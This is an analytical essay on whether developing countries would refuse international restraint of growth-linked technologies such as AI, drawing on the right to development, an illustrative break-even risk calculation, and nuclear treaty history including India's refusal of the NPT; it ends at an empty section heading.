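# Developing countries and international restraint of technologies linked to economic growth

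## The claim that developing countries will refuse technology bans

States sometimes agree to limit a technology they think is dangerous, as they did with biological weapons and with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A common objection to proposals for new limits is that developing countries will refuse because they are counting on the technology to make them richer, so there is little point in proposing limits. The objection applies to growth-linked technologies, meaning those that a government expects to raise income, health or productive capacity, whether or not the expectation is right. Restraint here means any agreed limit on a technology, from a permanent ban to a slower pace of development.

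### Joy's proposal and Hughes's reply

Much of the modern debate goes back to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Their products might copy themselves and could be made without rare materials or large plants, so a small group could do damage that had once required a state. Joy saw little promise in defensive shields or escape from the planet, so he proposed "relinquishment", or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He cited as precedents the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions and the treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

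Joy saw that the precedents were imperfect. Nuclear technology in 1945 had separated fairly well into civil and military parts, but the new technologies would not. Companies would be the ones pursuing them, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary commerce on a scale no treaty had attempted. He thought this difficult but solvable. He dealt more briefly with the growth that people would forgo, writing that growth had been largely a blessing for several hundred years but that there is "a limit to our material needs." That argument is better suited to people who have already benefited from those centuries of growth. A finance minister in a country where many households lack electricity has no obvious reason to accept it, which gives the objection about developing countries its force.

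James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued mainly from history. States have never managed to prohibit an entire dual-use technology, meaning one with both beneficial and destructive uses. After the Second World War, many scientists and peace activists called for a worldwide renunciation of nuclear weapons. Governments instead created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which oversees the safety of nuclear power and looks for weapons programmes hidden behind it. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) promise cures, energy and cleaner industry, so Hughes expected global bans on them to fare no better. He added that a complete ban would stop research that produces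 vaccines and other defences, and that giving up technology might be riskier in the long run than keeping it, since natural threats such as epidemics and asteroids would remain. He wanted worldwide regulation instead, with intrusive inspections and sanctions up to military force, but conceded that this might sound as quixotic as a ban.

The history supports a narrower conclusion than Hughes drew. No treaty has prohibited biology, but states did prohibit biological weapons while carrying on with biology, so his argument does not rule out limits on part of a technology. The refusals in his account come from the nuclear powers, which would not disarm, and from Washington and Moscow, which would not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. He mentions developing countries in only one sentence, about their insistence that talks to strengthen the biological weapons treaty should also help them acquire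 biotechnology for peaceful purposes.

A comment in an online forum discussion of AI risk attributes a much blunter version to Hughes, quoting him as predicting "no support" for any system of global governance that tried to withhold from developing countries "the right to emerging technologies." The quoted sentence is not in the 2007 chapter. It may come from a 2001 paper Hughes wrote on relinquishment, but the attribution rests on the comment. As quoted there, Hughes also expects strong global institutions within a couple of decades, and he expects them to regulate for safety, prevent weaponization and support the transfer of technology. He therefore predicts no support for denying developing countries technology, which the blunt version conflates with regulation that comes with access.

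Other writers call bans futile for reasons that have little to do with development. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, argued that many nations would never give up algorithmic capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, warned that abandoning broad areas of technology would push the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people, but it allowed for relinquishment "at the right level." These arguments may well be right, but they call for different remedies. A government that fears a rival's weapons would refuse a ban even if the technology had no commercial value, and an offer of development aid would not change its mind.

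### A treaty with the same rules for everyone

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to design a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI that states might sign. He insisted that it be global because a restricted activity can move to states that have not joined, a problem later writers call leakage. His example was Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to be the first to clone a human and threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. States also worry that their industries will fall behind those of unregulated countries. Wilson proposed addressing both problems with evenhanded rules that bind every state.

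Wilson expected governments to balk at regulating risks that looked speculative, so his scheme would first require a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives to find "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. That finding could oblige all parties to regulate the technology, or even to prohibit it until researchers knew more, and anyone who wished to continue would have to rebut the concern. When nobody could estimate a risk's probability, states would still guard against the worst case, as long as the cost was modest and did not draw money from other crucial investments. Wilson also expected governments to dislike giving experts so much power, so he let the parties overrule them by a majority or a two-thirds vote. Amendments would pass in a similar way and would bind all parties, including those that had voted against them.

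Wilson's recommendations are a thoughtful answer to governments that doubt the science or guard their sovereignty, but they offer much less to governments that are reluctant because they hope for growth. Wilson wanted "equitable geographic representation" on the expert body, but his recommendations give developing countries no money, technology or extra time. A laboratory standard that meets the test of modest cost in the United States may be too expensive for Malawi. Wilson's idea of evenhandedness is also in tension with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, often followed in environmental treaties, under which all states share a duty but richer states must do and pay more.

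Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, described another obstacle, a general "treaty fatigue" in which some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, while some developed countries dislike international law or do not want to spend more on it. A ministry with four people to cover every environmental agreement may stay out of a new one for lack of staff, without having any view about growth.

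### What a state might be refusing

"Refusing a ban" can describe quite different decisions, because restraint comes in several kinds.

A ban in the strict sense has no end date, while a moratorium is meant to end on a set date or once a condition is met. Hughes reports that the campaign organization ETC Group wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until investigators had settled the safety questions and governments had dealt with the social effects. Wilson suggested a moratorium on synthesizing certain highly lethal viruses until experts can prove that a vaccine works. Conditions like these may never be met, in which case the moratorium is effectively a ban. A government that fears permanent exclusion therefore has good reason to read the condition first.

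A phase-out gradually eliminates a product already in use, on a schedule that can be slower for some countries than for others. Pacing, a term from the 2026 debate over slowing AI, means slowing the development of the most capable systems so that safety work and oversight can catch up. Export controls differ because a supplier can withhold a technology without the consent of the countries denied it. Hughes valued such controls because they buy time for a wider agreement. The countries denied the technology have no agreement to refuse, but they can protest, find another supplier or build it themselves.

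Limits also differ in which activity they restrict. Joy wanted to limit research, the earliest stage. A limit on testing allows laboratory work but prohibits field trials or explosions. A limit on use lets people study and even build a technology but not deploy it, and a limit on trade keeps it from crossing borders. Limits sometimes target publication too. Hughes recounts that in 2005 Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who agreed on little else, jointly condemned the online release of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for international agreements against such releases.

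A state can easily accept one of these limits and reject a similar one. For example, a country with no company able to train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, gives up little, at least for now, by agreeing to a limit on training. It would give up much more by agreeing to a limit on using the models in its hospitals or on importing the chips that run them. A vote against one proposal is therefore weak evidence of the country's position on the next, and a claim that a country "opposes restraint" needs to specify the kind of restraint and the technology.

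### Blocs, votes and ratifications

International law has no single definition of a developing country. The United Nations officially lists only the least developed countries. Members of the World Trade Organization declare themselves to be developing, the World Bank sorts economies by income per head, and individual treaties have their own lists. Here the term means the states that negotiate as developing countries at the United Nations, chiefly in the Group of 77, because what matters in negotiations is which states bargain together. Seventy-seven governments founded the group in 1964, at the end of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development. It now counts 134 members, including China, which supports the group but does not regard itself as a member, so the group issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China." Its members range from rich states such as Singapore and Qatar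 to poor ones such as Chad and Haiti.

The African Group is the bloc through which the 54 African states negotiate in United Nations bodies. Most of its members also belong to the Group of 77, but it often takes its own positions. Neither bloc can commit its members. A bloc's statement records what its governments could all accept at the time, and each government later decides for itself whether to join a treaty.

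A treaty is made in several steps, and a refusal has a different effect at each. Only a member state or certain United Nations bodies can put an item on the agenda of the General Assembly, as Wilson and Baum point out, so a campaign group needs a government behind it. Negotiators in many forums then adopt a text by consensus, so one determined state can block it. Where a conference votes, the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. A signature signals that a government means to join, and ratification is its formal consent, usually after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires, and it binds only the states that have consented to it.

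The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was adopted by a large majority but is still not in force. In 1996 India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, citing disarmament and security rather than growth. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, including India and the United States. The United States Senate voted it down in 1999, which Joy took as a sign that giving up nuclear weapons would not be easy. By contrast, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, and entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed members.

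Developing countries could form a controlling majority under Wilson's voting rules, although critics of technology bans usually describe them as holdouts. The 134 members of the Group of 77 make up about 69 percent of the 193 members of the United Nations, slightly more than the two-thirds his rules require. If every state joined his treaty and the group voted together, developing countries could amend it or overrule its experts without votes from rich countries.

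### Three claims in one

The objection that opened the debate bundles together three claims:

1. Developing countries expect growth from the technology.
2. That expectation makes them refuse restraint.
3. Their refusal makes an agreement infeasible.

The first claim is about beliefs, so development plans, budgets and speeches can support it even if the growth never arrives. It may be true of Brazil but not of Burkina Faso.

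The second part of the claim is about causes, and it is the easiest to take for granted. A government may expect a great deal from a technology but refuse restraint for some other reason, such as a hostile neighbour, resentment of rules that others wrote, or a lack of staff. The claim would be supported if refusals were more common where governments expected more growth, and rare where they expected little. Another test is a side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit that a state receives for joining. If a government signs once the payment is large enough, then its hopes of growth affected how much it wanted in return for joining but did not make it refuse outright.

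Whether a refusal matters depends on which state refuses. Some states are pivotal, meaning that the refusal of any one of them would defeat the agreement's purpose. Most states are not pivotal for most technologies, because they could not build the dangerous technology soon, whether or not they signed. Leakage complicates this, because a country with no cloning laboratory becomes important if someone like Richard Seed moves there.

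The objection depends on all three claims, so evidence against any one of them is enough to defeat it as it stands. Defeating the objection would not make an agreement possible, however. If the second claim is false because governments refuse out of fear of their rivals, the agreement may still fail, and development funding will not prevent that.

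## The argument from the right to development

So far the objection has been a prediction that developing countries will refuse technology bans. It also has a moral version, according to which they would be right to refuse. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The technology would raise growth.
2. Growth matters more where people are poor.
3. Restraint would cost poor countries benefits that rich countries already have.
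4. Rich countries created the danger.
5. So poor countries may refuse restraint, or rich countries owe them compensation for accepting it.

A lot depends on whether the argument gives developing countries a right to refuse restraint or a claim to compensation for accepting it. A government that may refuse can leave the talks, while one with a claim to compensation has a reason to stay and bargain.

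### Fifty years of United Nations texts

On 1 May 1974 the United Nations General Assembly issued a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Many of the governments behind it were newly independent, and they complained that the rules of the world economy dated from a time when most developing countries "did not even exist as independent states." By their count, developing countries had 70 percent of the world's people and 30 percent of its income. They wanted control over their natural resources, regulation of multinational companies, better prices for raw materials, and money and technology to industrialize. The United States rejected the programme almost at once, and the debt crisis of the 1980s made it very hard to pursue. But its supporters had established an expectation that rich countries should hand technology over, and to governments that hold it, an agreement to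 withhold a technology looks like a step backwards.

The failure of the programme contributed to the Declaration on the Right to Development, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany were among those abstaining. Under Article 1, development is "an inalienable human right" belonging to every person and to all peoples, but General Assembly declarations do not bind states. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) is a binding treaty that includes a right to development, but only African states are parties to it, so it places no obligation on the United States or Japan. The United States later supported the right at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, where states promised to cooperate in realizing it but did not settle who would pay.

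Governments have also attached limits to the right. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, they agreed that states must fulfil it in a way that meets the needs of "present and future generations." At Vienna, they agreed that a lack of development does not excuse violations of other human rights. These limits would make it hard for a government to invoke the right to development as a defence for risking human extinction, which would kill everyone now alive and leave no future generations.

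The claim to compensation has a firmer basis in the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which richer states have heavier duties. Governments wrote it into the United Nations climate convention in 1992 on the grounds that industrialized countries had contributed more to the problem and were better able to deal with it. Developing countries argued that their emissions were necessary for survival while those of rich countries were luxuries. Critics answered that lighter duties would give developing countries an unfair economic advantage and that a climate treaty could not work without their participation. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) set limits only for listed industrial countries, whereas under the Paris Agreement (2015) every country sets its own contribution.

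The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" is hard to use to justify refusing restraint, because "common" means that every country has a duty. A poor country's duty may be lighter or start later, and someone else may pay for it. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, for example, applies the principle by covering developing countries' costs of compliance.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body that answers to its developing-country members, already applies these ideas to AI. Its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) calls for "policy space", meaning freedom for each country to write its own rules, and for technology transfer without intellectual property barriers or "restrictive end-use requirements" that would impede local adaptation. If read broadly, the demand about end use would conflict with many safety agreements, because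 a supplier that cannot attach conditions could not forbid a customer from using a model to design a pathogen. Yet the South Centre also supports some restraints, including limited bans. It wants a legally binding global baseline for accountability, and it would have governments strictly regulate AI in sensitive public decisions, such as criminal justice, or prohibit it where it cannot comply with human rights law.

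### Who made the danger, and who has the benefits

The premises about rich countries fit climate change fairly well. Industrialized countries burned coal and oil for two centuries, grew rich, and left the rest of the world with much of the damage.

AI is a messier case because the two grounds for differentiated responsibilities, contribution to the danger and ability to pay, pick out different countries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), most of the leading listed AI companies are based in the United States or China. China negotiates alongside the Group of 77, while Portugal is a rich country that has done almost nothing to create the danger. The United States and China would pay if responsibility depended on creating the danger, and Portugal would also have to pay if it depended on wealth. A negotiator would have to choose between the two grounds or combine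 them.

Whether rich countries "already have" the benefits depends on what an agreement restricts. Nobody has superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work, so a ban on building it would deny rich and poor countries the same thing. Existing AI, however, is used much more in rich countries. The World Bank reports that by April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Freezing use at those levels would revive the old complaint about nuclear agreements, that they divide countries into haves and have-nots. A freeze on training more capable models could have the opposite effect, because it would stop the leaders from pulling further ahead.

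### How much growth is at stake

Most estimates of AI's effect on growth concern the United States. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports a range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. The few studies of developing economies generally find much smaller gains. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an International Monetary Fund modelling study, finds that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

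AI helps most in knowledge-intensive services, and poorer countries have few of them, according to *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Only about one person in four in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, and by mid-2025 those countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's data centre capacity, according to the World Bank. The Bank for International Settlements, in *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026), found that infrastructure, skills and institutions amplify the gains from AI in some emerging economies and limit them in others.

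These forecasts may be too low. The main ones date from 2023 to 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Most also assume a single boost spread over about a decade, but AI that sped up science could keep raising growth.

The World Bank is more hopeful about what AI could do where experts are scarce. Its 2026 report suggests that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. One example is Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Ghana use by text message, at about $5 per student. In a randomized trial, Rori raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning. Another example is Nuru, a phone app that works offline and diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf more accurately than agricultural extension officers do. The World Bank concedes, though, that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find.

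These examples matter for restraint because they do not require anyone to build a more powerful model. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank's press release for the report, chief economist Indermit Gill says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers." Rori does use a large model, but one that already exists. Restrictions on frontier training would not affect either tool, but restrictions on exporting AI services might.

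However, small models get better as the frontier advances. The World Bank reports that the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that store what a model has learned) in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Over those two years, the price of a fixed amount of output of that quality fell from about $20 to a few cents. A halt at the frontier would probably slow this process, although engineers could keep compressing existing models. So a poor country that accepted a frontier moratorium would give up some of what it hopes to get from AI, but for some years that might be a fairly small part.

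### The wage advantage

Many poor countries began to industrialize by selling cheap labour, first in garments and assembly and more recently in call centres. If software or a robot can do the work for less than the cheapest worker, low wages stop attracting orders. A country can lose business this way without adopting any AI itself, for example when a bank in Chicago automates its customer service.

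There are signs of this in services. The World Bank finds growing pressure on countries that rely on outsourced office work, and reports that generative AI is reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with global connections. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, a research paper for the South Centre, discusses a World Bank economist's warning of "premature de-professionalization," in which employment in high-skilled services would peak earlier, at a lower share of the workforce, and while the country was still poorer. Danish also fears that the jobs hardest to automate may be the badly paid ones, which would be bad for countries with many young graduates. He also distrusts the larger growth forecasts, because many come from executives whose companies need the investment.

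Other evidence is more reassuring. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2 percent, close to the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. Employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. The wage advantage is therefore visibly eroding in some outsourcing, but its erosion in factories is still mostly a forecast.

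If the forecast is right, the argument from development can support restraint. A government that expects AI to destroy its export industries has reason to protect its growth by seeking slower AI, especially in the rich countries that buy its exports. Vietnam or Bangladesh might reasonably care more about how fast American and European firms automate than about its own access to the latest model.

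### Who bears the risk and who speaks for them

One reply to this argument is that a catastrophe would also kill the poor. If AI caused human extinction, people in countries that had contributed little to the danger would die too, and a lesser disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, would probably do more harm in countries with weak hospitals. Poor countries therefore have reason to care about AI risk, but it does not follow that the risk outweighs the benefits of growth. Poverty also kills people, and a government might accept some danger in exchange for the clinics and clean water that growth would pay for.

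Another reply is that governments do not always speak for the poor. The 1986 declaration gives the right to development to persons and peoples, and its preamble calls for their free participation and a fair distribution of the benefits. Danish describes data labellers in developing countries who work for low wages without job security, and communities near data centres that have faced blackouts and water shortages. A minister who rejects restraint in the name of development may be protecting gains that these people will never receive.

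The objection that an unrepresentative government cannot speak for its people applies to consent as well as refusal. Such a government can sign a ban its people would have rejected, and campaigners in California have no better claim to speak for a farmer in Malawi. Many of the poorest countries' governments have no worked-out position. According to the World Bank, Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

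### A break-even calculation

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk growth could justify, weighing faster growth from AI against a chance that it kills everyone. He observed that people with low consumption would be "more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to reach much higher living standards.

A simplified, purely illustrative version of his reasoning shows why. Suppose a person's welfare, or utility, is ln(c/c₀), where c is yearly consumption and c₀ is the level at which life is barely worth living. Death counts as zero. AI will double consumption if all goes well and will kill everyone with probability p. Without AI, consumption stays where it is. The gamble is worth taking if

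(1 − p) × ln(2c/c₀) ≥ ln(c/c₀),

which rearranges to

p ≤ ln 2 / ln(2c/c₀).

For a country at four times the bare minimum, the limit is ln 2/ln 8, or about 33 percent. For a country at sixty times the minimum, it is ln 2/ln 120, or about 14 percent. If the risk were between these limits, say 20 percent, the poorer country would go ahead and the richer one would stop. Below 14 percent both would go ahead, and above 33 percent neither would.

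The formula also qualifies the premise that growth matters more where people are poor. An extra hundred dollars does more for a poor person, but with logarithmic utility, doubling anyone's consumption adds ln 2 to their welfare. The gap between rich and poor arises because a richer person would lose more by dying, while the gain from doubling is the same.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the limits a long way:

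| Assumption (illustrative) | Poorer country (4c₀) | Richer country (60c₀) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI doubles consumption in both | 33% | 14% |
| AI doubles consumption in the richer country but adds only 26% in the poorer | 14% | 14% |
| Extra consumption loses its value faster, so that utility has a ceiling | 14% | 0.8% |
| The alternative is a ten-year delay that removes the risk, for people with forty years to live | 8% | 4% |

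The assumption that rich and poor countries gain equally is the one most at odds with the evidence. If AI helps rich countries much more, as the International Monetary Fund's model suggests, the poorer country's greater tolerance for risk can disappear. Averages hide the same problem within countries. If the doubling goes to a small elite, everyone else bears the risk without benefiting, so the most risk worth accepting for them is zero.

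The row about delay matters because many proposals are for a moratorium or for pacing. Under those, the country still gets the gain, but later, so refusing restraint saves it only the years of waiting. In the example, a ten-year wait takes away a quarter of the remaining forty years of higher consumption, which cuts the acceptable risk to a quarter. Real delays might not remove the risk, in which case the acceptable risk would be higher. Jones similarly writes that it may be best to put off using AI while safety work can still lower the danger.

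The starting points, 4 and 60, are also assumptions. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. With logarithmic utility, this implies that American consumption is roughly 400 times the bare minimum, and the highest acceptable risk for doubling it is about 10 percent. He also estimates that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. For a country that is poorer by that factor, the limit rises to about 25 percent.

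The calculation compares a person's possible gain with the same person's possible loss, so its percentages don't measure what a life is worth. People with little money often accept dangerous work for modest pay, but that doesn't mean their deaths matter less. A poor life has fewer units of welfare in the calculation only because c₀ and the value of death set the scale that way. Using those units to decide whom to protect would require a separate moral judgment, and a bad one. Being willing to take the gamble also doesn't give a country permission to impose it on its neighbours, or give an American company permission to impose it on Malawi.

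Jones's results depend heavily on the shape of the utility curve. With logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the best choice in his model is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best choice is to stop immediately. Jones acknowledges that he made these risk figures up. When he replaces logarithmic utility with a curve that has a ceiling, the tolerable total risk at a 1 percent yearly rate falls from 33 percent to 4 percent. In a fuller version of the model, even infinite consumption would justify only about a 7 percent risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how much AI risk a benevolent planner would accept for growth, similarly concludes that growth can outweigh a large chance of extinction only if utility has no ceiling. The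 logarithm has none, so the 33 and 14 percent limits come from a permissive model.

Medicine is the main exception. If AI also halved the death rate, Jones finds that the tolerable risk would rise from about 5 percent to 29 percent, even with a ceiling on utility, because people would be trading one risk of death against another. This could be a strong argument for poor countries, where people die younger, but existing medicines could prevent many of those deaths, and delivering them to patients does not require taking the risk of building superintelligence.

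### Would informed states refuse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no state would refuse if it understood the threat. They expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this, they argue, would want to join the treaty and help enforce it, whatever its hopes for growth. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies.

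The logic is sound if the risk is anywhere near what they say. At 95 percent, no country in the table would take the gamble, even for an extra doubling or two of consumption. Their argument does not require certainty, because in the basic example any agreed risk above 33 percent would be enough.

But they also describe a case in which AI has a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and they concede that some state might be reckless enough to try it. "Reckless" is a harsh word for a gamble that both countries in the basic example would accept, since 5 percent is well below their limits of 14 and 33 percent. Under the less permissive assumptions, with a ceiling on utility or a ten-year delay as the alternative, 5 percent falls between the two limits. The richer country would then want the ban and the poorer one would not,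 even if both fully understood the threat.

The reply therefore depends on a risk estimate far above the break-even point, and most of the disagreement is about whether that estimate is right. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute refusal to leaders who do not understand. On their view, this would include a finance minister who had read their book carefully and still put the risk at 5 percent. To persuade that minister, they would need to supply evidence for the higher estimate, because the minister has already taken self-preservation into account. The North Korean example is also less reassuring than it looks, because North Korea built its weapons even though it refrained from using them, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that building superintelligence is itself the fatal step.

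They would back persuasion with deterrence. They argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all treated an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, a leader who disagreed would probably not test them. They would accept military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Such a coalition might well keep a poorer country from building superintelligence, but it would do so without that country's agreement and without answering its claim to compensation.

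## The argument that restraint preserves an unequal order

A government may be willing to give up the growth a technology would bring and still reject an agreement because it would let the countries already ahead keep their lead. Such a government objects to its rank, or to who writes the rules, and money would do little to address that. One way to distinguish this objection from the argument about growth is to consider a limit that the leading states also accept, since a government that objects to inequality should agree to it, while one that wants the income would still refuse.

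Critics of unequal rules sometimes call them "technological apartheid", usually meaning that rich states deny useful technologies to poorer ones. Some who use the phrase add that the danger of dual use is only a pretext for keeping poor countries dependent. Iranian opponents of limits on their country's nuclear programme used it in the 2000s, and Pakistan made a similar complaint in 2026 when it warned about "gatekeeping" in AI. Nuclear technology and biology are good tests of the charge. The nuclear rules are openly unequal, while the main biological treaty applies the same prohibition to everyone and the dispute is over who can buy equipment.

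### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and Article III requires these parties to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to show they are not diverting civil material. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided a state keeps to Articles I and II. It also commits parties to facilitate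 the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Article II is the firmer half of this bargain. Its duty is immediate and precise, and inspectors check compliance, whereas Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the negotiations must lead to disarmament, and in 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals (InDepthNews, 2026). The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War weapons, but all five states still have nuclear arms and none has a date for giving them up.

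Even so, the treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Most developing countries that joined had no weapons programme and little prospect of one, so they gave up little under Article II and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either. Membership also made it easier to buy reactors and fuel. Some governments joined under pressure from Washington or Moscow. Others wanted help with civilian nuclear uses such as radiotherapy and pest control, although the Agency also assists some countries outside the treaty.

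Brazil and Argentina show how much rivalry with a neighbour can affect a country's willingness to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Both called the treaty discriminatory for decades, and each, wary of the other, ran nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. After civilian governments replaced military ones, the two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, when their rivalry had faded but the treaty was as unequal as before.

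The non-nuclear states also had a chance to leave the NPT in 1995, when its original 25-year term ended and its parties had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely without a vote, and in return the non-nuclear states obtained political commitments on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort at the conference, and Douglas Shaw attribute the extension partly to a belief that more nuclear-armed states would be bad for international security (The Nonproliferation Review, 1998). South Africa had dismantled its own small arsenal before majority rule, and its first post-apartheid government helped to broker the deal, having decided that an unequal treaty was better than none.

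### India's refusal

India called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 but refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty that emerged in 1968. It exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and tested five more in May 1998. A few months later, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, set out the government's case in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). If nuclear weapons made the five established powers safer, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He offered the world a choice between universal disarmament and equal security for all. In his view, the treaty's 1995 extension had ruled out disarmament by making the five powers' arsenals permanently legitimate.

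Part of India's record supports its claim that it objects to inequality rather than to restraint. It was an original party to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which forbid those weapons to everyone, and Singh cited this as evidence of its principles. The chemical convention required India to give up weapons it already had. It declared a stockpile in 1997 and spent more than a decade destroying it. But *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that the powerful states found these weapons easier to give up because they had more effective ones. India may have reasoned similarly about a weapon it did not much need.

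The 1996 test ban is a more awkward case, because its central rule barred every party from carrying out a nuclear explosion. Singh objected that the five nuclear-weapon states had carried out over 2,000 tests before the treaty opened, so a ban would ratify the status quo. Equal rules, Wilson's remedy for reluctant states, can therefore preserve a lead if some states have already done what the rules forbid. Singh also argued that making the treaty's entry into force depend on India was coercive and broke the law of treaties. That complaint is weaker, since India remained free to stay out. After its own tests, India announced a voluntary moratorium, and Singh wrote that the country now met the basic obligation of the ban it had rejected.

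This change of position suggests that India objected less to restraint than to being restrained while it was behind. Two states can become equal if the leader disarms or if the follower arms, but the effects on everyone else are very different. India had asked the leading states to disarm for decades before it armed itself. Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks of India's 1998 tests. *From nuclear adventurism to appeasement* (1998), an article in the Indian magazine Frontline, recalls that the American ambassador in 1974 had warned India's leaders of something like this, predicting that within ten years a general in Islamabad would have four bombs and demand Punjab and Kashmir back.

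Inequality may not have been the main reason for India's decision, since Singh himself wrote that the motive was security. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and India fought Pakistan in 1965. Singh also accused China of helping Pakistan build its weapons. One critic, in an article archived by South Asia Citizens Wire, pointed out that Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton on the day of the first 1998 tests cited only China and Pakistan, not the unequal nuclear order. Another critic, in Himal Southasian, rejected the security motive too, arguing that the threat to India had been falling and that the talk of nuclear apartheid was an excuse.

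Other accounts give the grievance more weight. In a book chapter posted by Brookings (2016), Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, traced them to "long-festering differences" over the rules. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and a widespread public thirst for international recognition.

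A comparison with Africa suggests that security was India's main reason for building the bomb. Singh wrote that only Africa and southern Asia lay outside the protection of any nuclear power. African governments had the same low place in the nuclear order as India but no nuclear-armed enemy on their borders, and in 1996 they signed the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes the continent a zone free of nuclear weapons. Resentment of the order probably made India's bomb more popular and easier to defend abroad, but it would not have been enough by itself to make India build one.

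### The suppliers' club and the right to enrich

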